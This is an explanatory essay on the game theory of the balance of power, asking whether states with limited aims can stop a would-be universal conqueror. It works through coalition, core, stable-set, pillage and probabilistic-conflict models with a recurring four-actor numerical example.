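# Can actors who care only about their own share of the world stop one that wants all of it?

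## What does the question ask, and what would count as stopping a conqueror?

A universal empire exists when one actor controls all, or nearly all, of a system of states. Rome built one around the Mediterranean, and people in early modern Europe feared that the Habsburgs, and later the kings of France, would build another. Most states in such a system do not seek this and would be content to keep what they hold. The question is whether actors like these can stop one that wants everything, when each decides for itself and no higher authority can enforce their promises.

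Historians and scholars of international relations mostly approach this question through the historical record. It is also a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory is useful here because several defenders face a single conqueror, and a plan that would save all the defenders may still require one of them to do something it would rather not do.

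### Who wants what

Suppose each actor has a slice, the part of the world's resources or territory that it holds and cares about. A *limited-aim actor* wants to keep its own slice and gains nothing from holding more. Game theorists express such wants as payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for an actor. If a limited-aim actor has a slice of 20 units, its payoff is 20 when it keeps the whole slice, 12 when it loses 8 units, and 0 when it loses everything. If it keeps its slice and also gains a neighbour's 15 units, its payoff is still 20.

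A *would-be conqueror* is a single actor that values every slice and seeks to control them all. If it starts with 45 in a world of 100, its payoff is 45 if nothing changes, 65 if it takes a slice of 20, and 100 if it takes everything.

In symbols, let h(i, j) be the amount of actor j's original slice that actor i holds at the end. The payoff of a limited-aim actor A is only h(A, A). The payoff of a conqueror K facing A, B and C is h(K, K) + h(K, A) + h(K, B) + h(K, C).

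A's payoff does not include B's slice, so A loses nothing directly when B falls. A has a reason to help B only if B's fall would make A's own slice less safe. A could still be dangerous under this definition, because it might want other land to feed its army, even if it does not value that land for itself.

Most real governments fall somewhere between the two types. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) formally models national leaders who want as many resources as they can get but temper that desire with the goal of ensuring their countries' survival. Such a leader would be a limited-aim actor if they did not want other countries' resources.

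### An example with four actors

In a simple example, a would-be conqueror with a strength of 45 faces three defenders with limited aims: A with 20, B with 20 and C with 15. Each actor's strength equals its share of the world, and allies combine their strengths. The stronger side wins. If the conqueror wins, it takes the shares of those it has beaten. If the defenders win, everyone keeps what they had, because the defenders don't want the conqueror's land. These rules leave out distance, luck, surprise and, for now, losses from fighting.

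A coalition is a set of actors that pool their strength against another actor or set. The defenders can form only a few:

| Defenders who fight together | Combined strength | Result against 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55 | win |
| A and B | 40 | lose |
| A and C | 35 | lose |
| B and C | 35 | lose |
| Any one alone | 20 or 15 | lose |

A, B and C win if all three act together, but any two of them lose, so the coalition needs C, the weakest, as much as it needs A or B.

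The coalition is strong enough if its members together hold more points than the conqueror. In a world of 100 points, the defenders can win together whenever the conqueror holds fewer than 50. If the conqueror held 51, they would lose by two points even if they all stayed loyal, whatever they wanted or promised.

The members' combined strength doesn't determine whether each of them wants to stay in the coalition. To find out, we can check whether the actors' strategies form an *equilibrium*, meaning that no actor would do better by changing its own strategy while everyone else's stayed the same.

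If each defender loses 2 points by fighting and A joins B and C, the coalition wins and A ends with 18. If A stays at home, B and C lose with 35 against 45, and the conqueror now holds 80. A then ends with 0 if the conqueror turns on it, or keeps its 20 if the conqueror leaves it alone. If A estimates the chance of being left alone at p, staying at home gives it 20p on average, so it prefers to stay at home whenever p is above 0.9. If each defender loses 10 points by fighting instead of 2, A prefers to stay at home whenever p is above 0.5. The full coalition's strength is 55 in every case, so that strength alone doesn't determine whether A joins.

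A second difficulty is that "nobody fights" is also an equilibrium, in which the conqueror takes everything. If A expects to fight alone, it has 20 against 45, so it would lose its slice and pay for the war as well. If only B fights, A's help brings the total to 40, which is still too little. A does better to stay at home in both cases, and B and C can reason the same way. A game can have several equilibria, some much worse for the players than others. Showing that a defending coalition is an equilibrium therefore shows that it could hold once it existed, but not how the defenders would form it.

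The definition also covers only departures by a single actor. It excludes cases where B and C leave together, or where the conqueror offers A a deal. So a coalition might be an equilibrium and still break up if two actors strike a bargain.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

"Stopping a conqueror" can mean that no one conquers everything, that no one is eliminated, or that there is no war. Writers on the balance of power have often failed to distinguish these outcomes, and the four-actor example shows how much they differ.

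If A and B seize C's share and divide it equally, each has 27.5 and together they have 55, while the conqueror still has 45. The conqueror is no closer to universal empire, and may be further from it, because two actors can now do what previously took three. But C has been eliminated. Actors with limited aims would not want C's land for its own sake, though they might seize it for the strength it brings, and the motive makes no difference to C.

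War is also distinct from the other two. If all three defenders surrender on the first day, the conqueror holds 100 without any fighting. If all three fight and win, there has been a war, but every actor survives it.

Formal theorists have generally used survival as their standard. *System stability* means that no actor can be eliminated. In their 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose describe it as a situation in which no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, an article on simulating such systems over the internet, similarly defines it as a condition in which each state can guarantee its own survival. A system in which every actor has survived so far may therefore still be unstable, if one actor has the means to destroy another.

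Ordeshook and colleagues also set a stricter condition, resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others, and nobody gains by taking. System stability allows borders to shift and provinces to change hands, so long as no actor becomes vulnerable to elimination. In the example, there is little room for such shifts. If the conqueror takes six points from the defenders, its total rises from 45 to 51 and theirs falls from 55 to 49. All four actors still exist, but the system is no longer stable because the conqueror can now beat the other three combined.

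The international relations theorist Hedley Bull made similar distinctions in *The Anarchical Society*. According to reading notes on the book in the Saass22 Wiki, Bull credited the general balance of power with preventing the system from becoming a world empire, and local balances with protecting weaker states from absorption. Preserving the system of states sometimes requires war, so peace was not the chief purpose of either kind of balance. Bull listed war, along with diplomacy and international law, among the institutions that a balance makes possible.

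The standard for success also depends on whose aims we use. The conqueror wants 100, so it fails if it ends with 80. Each defender wants its own slice. Suppose the conqueror takes B and C, stops at 80 and never moves again. There is no universal empire and A has everything it wanted, but B and C have nothing. "Stopping" therefore has a weak sense, in which the conqueror falls short of the whole, and a strong sense, in which every defender keeps its slice. The strong sense corresponds to system stability, but wars can still happen under either.

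### The balance-of-power claim

The best-known reason to expect defenders to succeed is the balance of power, which here means the claim that when one power threatens to dominate, the others combine against it. The phrase has many other uses. *Balance of Power and System Stability* quotes a complaint by Ordeshook and colleagues that scholars could not agree whether it meant a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description of international systems, the goals of decision makers, or advice on how to achieve peace. In *Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, Andersen argues that the academic debate over "practice" and "theory" is a product of the long history of balance-of-power rhetoric.

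David Hume gave that claim its classic statement in 1752, in *Of the Balance of Power*. The Treaty of Utrecht had already invoked the balance of power in 1713, and Hume asked whether the idea was modern or only the phrase. He answered that the idea was ancient, because the reasoning behind it was too obvious for the Greeks to have missed. Among them, he wrote, "every prevailing power was sure to meet with a confederacy against it". Athens supported Thebes against Sparta, then switched to Sparta's side after Thebes won at Leuctra. When Antigonus seemed about to reunite Alexander's conquests, the other generals who had divided them combined against him and beat him at Ipsus.

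Hiero, king of Syracuse, gave the clearest statement of the reasoning that Hume found. Hiero was an ally of Rome, yet he sent help to its rival Carthage when Carthage was in trouble. According to the Greek historian Polybius, whom Hume quotes, Hiero judged that he needed Carthage to survive if he was to keep both his dominions in Sicily and Rome's friendship, because Rome could do as it pleased once Carthage fell. Hiero is very nearly a limited-aim actor by the definition above. He had no designs on Carthage and no special love for it, but he helped protect its share because he thought the safety of his own depended on doing so.

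Hume allowed that the Greeks may have changed sides more from envy or a wish to lead the others than from cautious policy, but he thought the effects were the same either way. He also acknowledged that Rome was a large exception. Its ambition should have provoked a general alliance against it, but none formed, and Rome subdued its neighbours one after another, several of them while they were helping it. Hume blamed short-sighted princes, and thought the rulers of his own day were not much better at practising the maxim, even though it had become familiar to writers. His version is therefore good advice for rulers, but how well it predicts their behaviour depends on how wise they are.

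Hume also thought that enormous monarchies decay soon after they arise, even without a coalition against them, because the nobility will not serve on remote frontiers and the defence of the state passes to mercenaries with no loyalty to it. An empire that decays this way has failed to last, but nobody stopped it from forming, and the actors it absorbed may no longer exist when it falls.

Later scholars gave names to the choices that face a threatened state:

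- *Balancing* is joining or arming against the actor that threatens to dominate.
- *Bandwagoning* is joining the threatening actor, for safety or for a share of the spoils.
- *Buck-passing* is leaving the cost of resistance to others.

In the example, A balances if it allies with B and C, or if it builds up its own strength from 20 to 26, after which A and B can win with 46 even without C. If C bandwagons, the conqueror's side has 60 and A and B have 40. Only the hope of safety could lead C to do this, since by definition it gains nothing from spoils. If A passes the buck, it stays at home and hopes that B and C will stop the conqueror, but they have only 35 against 45 and will fail.

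The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz turned Hume's maxim into a general theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The theory requires only that there be no authority above the states, a condition he called anarchy, and that the states want to survive. Waltz borrowed from economics the idea that competition can produce results that no competitor intends, as when firms that each want a high profit drive the price down. In the same way, he argued, states that look after their own safety will tend to produce balances, even if their rulers are not wise and none of them is trying to. In his theory, states that are free to choose join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them.

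Waltz assumed that states seek at least their own preservation and at most universal domination, and he explicitly held that balances of power form even if some or all states seek domination. His theory therefore covers a world with one would-be conqueror and many actors who want only to survive, which at first glance looks like one of the easier cases for it.

Waltz added, though, that the weaker side is safer only if its coalition becomes strong enough to deter or defeat an attack. Defenders of 20, 20 and 15 facing 45 meet that condition only if all three join. His prediction was also looser than system stability, because he expected a balance, once upset, to be restored in one way or another but did not claim that every state would survive in the meantime. If the conqueror swallowed C, and A and B then armed until they could hold it off, the outcome would largely fit his prediction even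 though C was gone.

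## Is fear of being next enough to hold a coalition together?

Hiero helped Carthage because he expected Rome to do as it pleased once Carthage had fallen. Since the 1980s, game theorists have asked how well a system of states would survive if every ruler looked ahead like this. They started with a game in which no player looks ahead and very few survive.

In the simple majority game, players divide a fixed prize, and any coalition with more than half of the total strength can impose any division. The four actors from the earlier example have strengths of 45, 20, 20 and 15, and the prize is the whole world of 100 units. The conqueror can win with any one defender, since together they have at least 60. The three defenders, A, B and C, can also win together, with 55.

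The *core* of a game is the set of divisions that no coalition has both the strength and the wish to overturn. Here the core is empty. A winning coalition that holds less than 100 units could take the rest and make all its members richer, so a division in the core would have to give all 100 to every winning coalition. The conqueror and A are a winning coalition, so B and C would get nothing. The conqueror and B are another, so A would get nothing either. A, B and C are a third, so the conqueror would also get nothing. That leaves nobody to hold the 100 units, so whatever bargain the actors strike, some coalition can break it.

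In a parliament this would only mean endless bargaining, because a party that loses a vote keeps its seats and can bid again the next day. But an actor that loses its land also loses the strength it needs to bid again. Suppose the conqueror and A seize the 35 units of B and C, and the conqueror takes 20 of them. The conqueror now has 65 and A has 35, so it can conquer A next. Both could be safe only if they ended with exactly 50 each. If actors keep acting this way, the world ends up with one survivor or two equal ones, which makes it hard to explain why any larger system of states has lasted.

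### Looking ahead

Niou and Ordeshook thought that cooperative game theory had so far done little to justify what scholars believed about the balance of power. They considered it critical to assume that leaders look past the present war. Before fighting or joining an alliance, leaders work out what game their action will leave them in and how they will fare in it. A would then see that a conqueror with 65 units would eliminate it, and would refuse the deal even though it stood to gain 15 units.

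The actors in the model have a fixed total of resources, which they can divide as finely as they like and hand to one another. These resources are both what they want and what they fight with. A coalition with more than half of the total is certain to beat the rest, and the fight uses up no resources. Everyone knows what everyone else has. Each actor wants as much as it can get but puts survival ahead of any gain. No outside authority enforces promises.

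Under these assumptions, an actor with more than half of the resources can take everything, so nobody who hopes to survive will help another actor get past half. Once an actor holds exactly half, the distribution stops changing. The others together can match that actor but can't beat it. It can't beat them either unless one of them helps it or stands aside, and whoever did so would then face an actor with more than half. The others also can't rob one of their own number without its help, because every coalition with more than half must include it. Only more resources would tempt it to help, and those would take it past half.

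Niou and Ordeshook describe what happens before that point as an exchange of proposals. A *threat* is a winning coalition's proposal for a new distribution in which all its members gain at someone else's expense. A *counterthreat* is a threatened actor's reply, which offers members of that coalition something better if they leave it. The counterthreat is *viable* if the actor making it will still survive after the others reply.

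Suppose five actors have 20 units each, and four of them threaten to divide the fifth's land, which would give them 25 each. The fifth can instead invite two of the four to help it rob the other two, offering them 35 each and keeping 30 for itself. Those two prefer this offer because 35 is more than 25. The new victims can respond by giving 30 of their combined 40 units to one of their attackers. That attacker then has 50, which is better than 35, and it can gain no more. The final distribution is 50, 20, 20, 5 and 5, so all five actors survive, though two are much poorer.

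Niou and Ordeshook proved that such a system is stable, meaning that nobody can eliminate any of its actors, if and only if every actor is essential. An *essential actor* belongs to at least one winning coalition that would stop winning without it, so it always has something to offer the others when they threaten it. An inessential actor adds nothing to any coalition, so those who could win have no reason to listen to its offers. They also proved that a system has resource stability, meaning that its distribution of resources stays fixed, only when one actor holds exactly half of the resources.

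### Three worked cases

In an example of Niou and Ordeshook's, five countries hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40. The total is 300, so a winning coalition needs more than 150. Every country is essential, because the largest loses alone but wins with any one of the others. Suppose countries 1, 2 and 3 threaten to divide the land of 4 and 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
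| If the threat succeeds | 140 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| If 4 and 5 each give 15 to country 1 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Country 1 does better by accepting the gift than by fighting. A gift of 21 units would have been enough to beat the attackers' offer of 140, but it would have left country 1 free to accept another bid. With 150, country 1 has nothing more to bargain for. If the attackers had offered it 150 in the first place, the gift would only have matched their offer, and country 1 would have to prefer getting the land peacefully. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (1986) states this condition explicitly in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*.

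The same reasoning applies to the would-be conqueror with 45, facing A with 20, B with 20 and C with 15. All four are essential. If the conqueror, A and B threaten to divide C's land so that they end with 48, 26 and 26, C can give the conqueror 5 units. The distribution becomes 50, 20, 20 and 10, so C keeps two-thirds of its land and the conqueror has 2 units more than the war would have left it. C can use the same kind of transfer to block the plan in the previous section, where A and B seized C's share for themselves.

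C's gift does weaken the position of A and B, because it wipes out the 10-point lead that the three defenders had over the conqueror. If even one defender stayed out of a war, the conqueror would win. This doesn't happen in the model because each defender knows it would be next, and because fighting uses up no resources, so a defender saves nothing by staying out. The gift also has to be exactly 5 units to freeze the division of the world, since a gift of 6 would let the conqueror take all of it.

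If four actors have 100, 90, 80 and 10 units of land, a winning coalition needs more than 140 of the 280 total. Any two of the three large actors can win together, but none can win with only the smallest, so the smallest is inessential. It can't save itself by giving all its land to the largest, which would then have only 110. The other three can divide its 10 units and end with, say, 104, 93 and 83. Each is still essential, so none has to fear being next.

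The smallest actor would be essential with the same 10 units if the other three held 135, 80 and 55, because the largest would need its help to pass 140. The smallest actor could then save itself by giving up 5 units. The fear of being next protects an actor only when its disappearance would endanger another, and that depends on how strength is divided among the others.

Every actor in the model would take the whole world if it could do so safely, and the one with 45 units is dangerous because of its size, not because it wants more than the others. The result is therefore stronger than the question requires, since even a world of only greedy actors can be stable if they are farsighted and all of them are essential.

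Quincy Wright, an American scholar of war, wrote in 1942 that a balance of power should convince every state that aggression would meet "an invincible combination of the others". Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, quote this at the head of their chapter and conclude, as earlier scholars had, that stability is possible. Yet C survives by making the strongest actor stronger, which is close to the opposite of balancing. The combination of the others matters only afterwards, when it keeps the conqueror at 50.

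### Allies who can't trust each other

In cooperative game theory, coalitions can usually make agreements that bind their members. Wagner instead modelled the balance of power as a non-cooperative game, in which actors take turns and each chooses for itself after seeing the earlier moves. He found that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one actor's gain is always another's loss.

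In Wagner's explanation, two attackers can turn on each other before they eliminate their victim. Suppose X has 40 units, Y has 35 and Z has 25, and X and Y attack Z together. Z can send its whole army against Y and let X advance unopposed. X needs only 10 more units to reach half of the world, and Y can't let it go past half, so Y has to turn against X while Z still exists. In Wagner's model, the amount Z keeps depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb land and how long the others take to redirect their forces. He suggested that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany might be an example of such a conflict between attackers.

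Binding agreements can therefore make a system less stable. If X and Y could sign a treaty that fixed each one's share of Z and prevented either from attacking the other later, they could safely destroy Z. Without such a treaty, each has to worry about how much the other is taking. William Riker, an American political scientist, applied cooperative game theory to coalitions in 1962. Wagner argued that the flaw in Riker's account was its hidden assumption that someone would enforce the partners' agreement. Nobody enforces the defenders' promises to each other either, so anarchy can hurt them as well as the attackers.

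Wagner also found that, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number of actors is three. The theorem about essential actors may help explain why. When three actors each hold less than half, any two of them together hold more than half, so all three are essential. With two actors, both are essential only if they are exactly equal. With four or more, some actors may be too small to be essential, like the one with 10 units above.

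Some distributions of strength in Wagner's model produce peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these are unequal. This contradicts the common idea that equal strength keeps the peace, though it fits the theorem in which one actor holds exactly half.

Wagner's work also casts doubt on the gift that saved C. He acknowledged that a victim would lose less if it could give an attacker exactly enough to reach half. But this works only if the other attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If A and B learned that C was about to give the conqueror 5 units, they could offer C a better deal and join it against the conqueror. C would still survive and would probably keep more of its share. The defenders' coalition would then form because A and B feared what C might do.

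In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) built a non-cooperative version of their theory to see whether states could keep their sovereignty when no outsider enforces agreements. They concluded that anarchy produces stability in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one".

### When wealth is power

In *Majority rule with dollar voting*, the economist J. S. Jordan (2001) approached the same problem through the theory of property. The paper studies a majority game in which each player's votes equal its wealth, so a coalition with more than half the wealth can take everything. Unlike the simple majority game with fixed votes, this one has a core, but it contains only the extreme divisions in which one player owns everything or two players own half each. The conquest story above reached the same endings.

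Jordan then turned to an older concept, the *stable set*, a collection of divisions in which none can overturn another, but any division outside the collection can be overturned by at least one inside it. One division overturns another when the players who gain from the change are strong enough to force it. In Jordan's game, the stable set contains every division in which one player holds half the wealth. It also contains equal divisions among any power of two players (one, two, four, eight and so on).

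Three equal players are not safe in this game, because two of them can rob the third and end with half each, after which neither can rob the other. Four equal players are safe. Robbing one of them takes the other three, who would then be three equal players, one of whom would be the next victim. Since none of them can be sure who that would be, the fourth player keeps its wealth. Only fear of being next protects the fourth player, but this protection depends on the number of players, and five equal players would not be safe.

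The stable set also includes the division in which one player owns everything, so a universal empire, once it exists, is as stable as any balance. The theory doesn't predict which stable division a real system would reach.

The later paper *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) allows any coalition to rob any weaker one, even if the coalition holds less than half of the total. After C's gift to the conqueror, the conqueror holds 50, A and B hold 20 each, and C holds 10. Under the majority rule, A and B can't rob C, because they have only 40 together. Under the pillage rule, they need only be stronger than C, so they can take its last 10 units and divide them equally, which leaves them with 25 each. The conqueror still has 50, so it has no reason to interfere.

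That new distribution can last if the actors look ahead. The actor with 50 could rob one of the actors with 25 if the other stood by, but it would then have 75 and could rob the bystander too. If the bystander expects this, it will side with the victim, and the attacker cannot win with 50 against 50. Jordan proved that the stable set in pillage games corresponds to this kind of foresight (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023, *Asymmetric majority pillage games*). That set contains the divisions that nobody can overturn when everyone shares consistent expectations about what would happen next.

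Kerber and colleagues examined what happens when an actor's strength is its wealth plus an intrinsic strength, which could represent good soldiers or a mountainous country. If two actors have 50 units each and a third has no wealth but an intrinsic strength of 1, the third can join either of them and beat the other by 51 to 50. The balance between the two is no longer in the core. In games with three actors, they found that there is often no stable set. The balances in the earlier theory depend heavily on wealth and power being the same thing.

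### If the stronger side can lose

All these models assume that the stronger side is certain to win. In *Power Consolidation* (2025), Mattias and Tigran Polborn dropped that assumption to model power struggles within a ruling group. They built on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in which the stronger side always wins and removes the losers completely. The Polborns did not design their model for struggles between states, but they note that these raise similar problems.

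In that earlier work, fear of being next keeps everyone at peace. Suppose four actors have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. Nobody wants to help the strongest eliminate another actor, because the strongest would then be stronger than all the remaining actors combined. The three smaller actors could together beat the strongest, 21 to 20, but the actor with 11 could then eliminate the other two, so those two won't join the attack.

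In the 45, 20, 20 and 15 world, the defenders would have the same fear if they tried to eliminate the conqueror. C knows that A and B could join forces against it once the conqueror was gone. C is therefore safer while the conqueror exists, much as Hiero was safer while Carthage existed. C would have good reason to help defend A and B, but equally good reason to refuse to help them eliminate the conqueror.

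Polborn and Polborn replaced the stronger side's certain victory with a probability. If the attackers have combined strength a and the defenders have combined strength d, the attackers win with probability a^α / (a^α + d^α), where α measures how much strength matters. A side with strength 55 against 45 wins 55% of the time when α is 1, about 60% when α is 2, and about 83% when α is 8. As α grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win.

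In their analysis, two actors that face a common attacker always prefer to fight together when α is above 1. An actor with less than half the total strength never wants to fight the other two combined. With 45 against 55 and α at 2, for example, it would win everything about 40% of the time, so it would average about 40 by fighting, compared with the 45 it keeps in peace. But an actor with slightly more than half does want to attack, and one with exactly half is indifferent between attacking and peace. If it attacked, its victims would face even odds of losing everything, so a world frozen with one actor at exactly half is much less safe than in Niou and Ordeshook's model.

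In a three-actor world, the trouble usually comes from the middle actor, which can start a war that the weakest then has to join. Suppose the strengths are 45, 35 and 20, with α at 8. If the middle actor proposes a joint attack on the strongest, the weakest refuses, because it would have to win that war and then beat a partner with nearly twice its strength. Its chance of doing both is about 0.9%. But the middle actor can attack anyway. If the weakest stays out, it will probably have to face the strongest alone, and its chance of survival falls to about 0.3%. Joining raises that to 0.9%, so it joins. The middle actor then ends up with everything about 82% of the time.

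In this case the weakest actor looks ahead, but that doesn't save it. Polborn and Polborn found that peaceful distributions among three actors are rare at every value of α and practically disappear when α is above 20. But their actors have fewer ways to protect themselves than Niou and Ordeshook's, because losers lose everything and a weak actor can't give up part of its share to stay safe. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about the theory, which depends on divisible land as well as on certain victory.

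### Costs, geography and information

Polborn and Polborn give an example in which the destruction caused by war makes actors less safe. Three actors have 50, 40 and 10, α is 2.2, and they remain at peace if war destroys nothing. Polborn and Polborn then assume that war destroys part of the prize, and more of it when the two sides are evenly matched. A war between 50 and 10 would destroy about 3% of the prize, while a later war between 50 and 40 would destroy about 38%.

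The strongest actor now attacks the weakest, and the middle one stays out. The middle actor is safe because a second war would destroy too much for the strongest to want one. Its only reason to protect the weakest was the fear of being next, which it no longer has.

Strength also depends on where an actor uses it. An army that can defend a mountain pass may be useless across a sea, and a province may be worth less to its new owner than to its old one. In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) let geography affect how well countries attack and defend, and used this to formally define a "balancer" and a "central power". In their stable systems, only particular countries can be the balancer, and their example is Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Ordeshook and colleagues later added war costs, uneven growth, and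 the preventive wars that such growth can provoke to the theory.

The assumption of full information may be the hardest to accept, since the safety of the whole system can depend on a few units, and real governments make larger mistakes than that about each other's armies. Suppose C believes that the conqueror has 45 units and the defenders have 55 between them, when the true figures are 47 and 53. C gives the conqueror 5 units, expecting a stable split of 50 against 50. The conqueror instead has 52 and can take everything, even though C reasoned correctly from what it believed.

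### Friends and enemies

The models so far allow any actor to ally with any other. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (Zhang, Li and Mei, 2025) instead starts with fixed friendships and hostilities. Each country divides its power between attacking enemies, supporting friends and protecting itself. A country is in danger if the power used to attack it exceeds its own power, minus what it gives to friends, plus what they give to it. If the two amounts are equal, its position is precarious, but it survives.

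Each country cares first about its own survival. After that, it wants as many of its friends as possible out of danger and as many of its enemies as possible unsafe. It may sacrifice one friend if that improves the total. Zhang and colleagues proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium in which no country is in danger and none sends power to a friend.

The four-actor world shows how this can happen. The conqueror is the enemy of A, B and C, who are all friends. It sends 20 units against A, 20 against B and 5 against C. A and B each send all 20 of their units against the conqueror, while C sends 5 and keeps 10 for itself. A, B and the conqueror are in precarious positions and C is safe. The conqueror can't make all three defenders unsafe, because that would take 55 units and it has only 45. The defenders already have everything they want, so no actor gains by changing its plan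 alone. The defenders hold the conqueror off without helping each other, because each ties down part of the conqueror's army.

When tested on data about national power and alliances during the Second World War, the model predicted which countries were safe with above 70% accuracy in each year. This is some evidence that we can work out who is likely to survive by adding up friends, enemies and power. But the friendships were inputs to the model, so we can't tell from this test whether fear of being next created them.

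The conqueror in this game is also unusual in that it wants its enemies to be unsafe and gains nothing by taking their land. A conqueror that wanted land could send all 45 units against A, take A's 20, and use them against B. The basic version of the game leaves this out because each country's power is fixed, even when it defeats another.

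## Does wanting little help or hurt the defenders?

In most of the models so far, every actor would take more land if it could do so safely, but the three defenders in the four-actor example want only their own slices. This affects which attacks they would join, which victims they would help and how much they would risk.

Wanting little helps the defenders in the simple majority game. When every actor wants more, the core (the set of divisions that no coalition can change to the benefit of all its members) is empty, so no division of the world is secure. Suppose instead that a conqueror with 45% of the world wants everything, while A with 20%, B with 20% and C with 15% want only to keep what they have. The conqueror needs a partner to get past 50%, but no defender gains by joining it, because each already has all it wants. The three defenders could beat the conqueror together, but they don't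 want its land. No coalition can make all its members better off, so the starting division is in the core.

In the pillage game, limited aims hurt the defenders by making it hard for the actor under attack to find help. An attacker needs only to be stronger than those who resist it. The conqueror can attack A with a strength of 45 against 20, and B and C neither gain nor lose directly when A's slice changes hands. If B were greedy, A could offer it some land in return for help. But B doesn't value land outside its own slice, so A can appeal only to B's fear of being next. Limited aims also make it hard for the conqueror to find partners.

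Fear can also remove the benefit. If A and B fear the conqueror, they might still seize C's land to make themselves stronger, so satisfied actors can be trusted to leave each other alone only while they feel safe.

### Strong actors with small appetites

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society with a fixed stock of goods, in which each actor can consume only a limited amount. Everyone knows how the actors rank by strength, and a stronger actor can take anything from a weaker one at no loss to itself. The ranking can represent kinds of power other than brute force. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), who restate the model, mention seniority, rhetoric and charm.

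A *jungle equilibrium* is a division of the goods in which no actor is both willing and able to take something from a weaker actor. Let z(i) be the bundle of goods actor i holds, X(i) the set of bundles it can consume, and z(0) the goods nobody holds. The division is an equilibrium if, for every actor i, X(i) contains no bundle that i prefers to z(i) and could put together from z(i) plus either z(0) or the holdings of one weaker actor.

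Such an equilibrium always exists and is easy to construct. The strongest actor picks the best bundle it can consume from the whole stock, the second strongest picks from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Under standard assumptions about preferences, this is the only equilibrium. It is also efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The strongest actor has its favourite bundle, so any change that does it no harm must leave that bundle unchanged. The same then holds for the second strongest, and for everyone below.

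In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the goods are houses, there are as many houses as actors, and each actor can live in only one. The strongest takes the house it likes best and leaves the rest to the other actors. Even the weakest gets a house, though it may be the one that nobody else wanted.

We can put the four-actor world into this model by treating land as the only good and ranking the conqueror first, then A, B and C. Let A, B and C have room for 20, 20 and 15 units. The result depends on how much the conqueror can consume:

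| Conqueror's limit | Conqueror | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 55 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 45, everyone keeps what they started with, and no defender has to act. As the limit rises, the weakest lose first. Even if the conqueror takes its extra 10 units from A, A can replace them by taking 10 from C.

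An actor in the jungle wants 20 units and doesn't care which, while a limited-aim actor as defined here wants its own 20. If the conqueror takes half of A's slice, C's land is no substitute, so A has no reason to take land from C unless A needs the extra strength.

The greedy actor's rank also matters, because limited aims protect a weak actor in the jungle only if every stronger actor has them. If C, the weakest, wanted the whole world and the others kept their limits, nothing would change, because C could not take land from anyone. If A were the greedy one instead, the conqueror would keep its 45, A would have 55, and B and C would have nothing.

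Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption, the strongest actor would get everything, which would make the equilibrium uninteresting. They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They accept that the desire for wealth may have no such limit, since wealth brings influence and status, but they leave that desire, and therefore any would-be conqueror, out of the model.

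They suggest another reading, in which the limit is the most an actor can protect. A conqueror might then stop at 55 because it couldn't hold any more, even though it wanted more. On this reading, the equilibrium may no longer be efficient.

The jungle also has no coalitions, so A, B and C can't pool their 55 units. Each faces the conqueror alone, and the ranking decides who wins. Piccione and Rubinstein planned to add coalitions and reported that early results suggested "coalition stability is a subtle issue".

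### How much would each actor gamble?

In the jungle, the stronger actor always gets its way, so there is no risk. When the outcome of a war is uncertain, an actor's limited aims also affect whether it will start one.

Suppose an actor holds 10 of the world's 100 units of land and can stake them all on a war that will leave it with everything or nothing. Its chance of winning is p, and the fighting itself destroys nothing of value. If the actor values every unit equally, war is worth 100p on average and peace is worth 10, so it will attack whenever p is above 0.1. If it places no value on land beyond its first 10 units, war is worth only 10p on average. That is less than peace is worth unless victory is certain, so it never gambles.

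Other actors want more land but value each extra unit less than the one before, so we can represent the value they place on their holdings as the square root of the amount they hold. Still others might count anything short of universal empire as failure.

| How the actor values land | Value of 10 units | Value of 100 units | Attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at its own slice | 10 | 10 | never attacks |
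| Square root | 3.2 | 10 | 32% |
| Linear | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Only total control counts | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The would-be conqueror in the four-actor example is linear, so it is ambitious but not reckless. It has 45 units and will risk them all only if its chance of winning is better than 45%. When α is 2 in Polborn and Polborn's formula, its chance against the united defenders is lower than that, so it doesn't attack. When α is 0.5, luck matters more than strength, and it attacks because its chance rises to about 47.5%. The last actor in the table would attack in both cases.

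A capped actor is cautious only about gambling for more than its slice, so it can also take big risks once it has lost part of that slice. If the conqueror has already taken 12 of A's 20 units, A would stake its remaining 8 on any chance above 40% of getting all 20 back.

### Weak punishments and strong threats

The 45% threshold assumes that the conqueror loses everything if its attack fails. But defenders with limited aims may stop fighting once they have repelled the attack, which makes attacking much less risky.

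Suppose the war uses up 5 of the conqueror's units whether it wins or loses. Victory then leaves it with 95. If the defenders stop at the old border, defeat leaves it with 40, so attacking gives it an average of 95p + 40(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning. This is more than the 45 it has in peace whenever p is above about 9%. If the defenders would take 20 units as a punishment, the threshold rises to 33%, and if they would take everything, it rises to 47%. Greedy defenders would deter the conqueror better, because it would expect them to take its land if they won.

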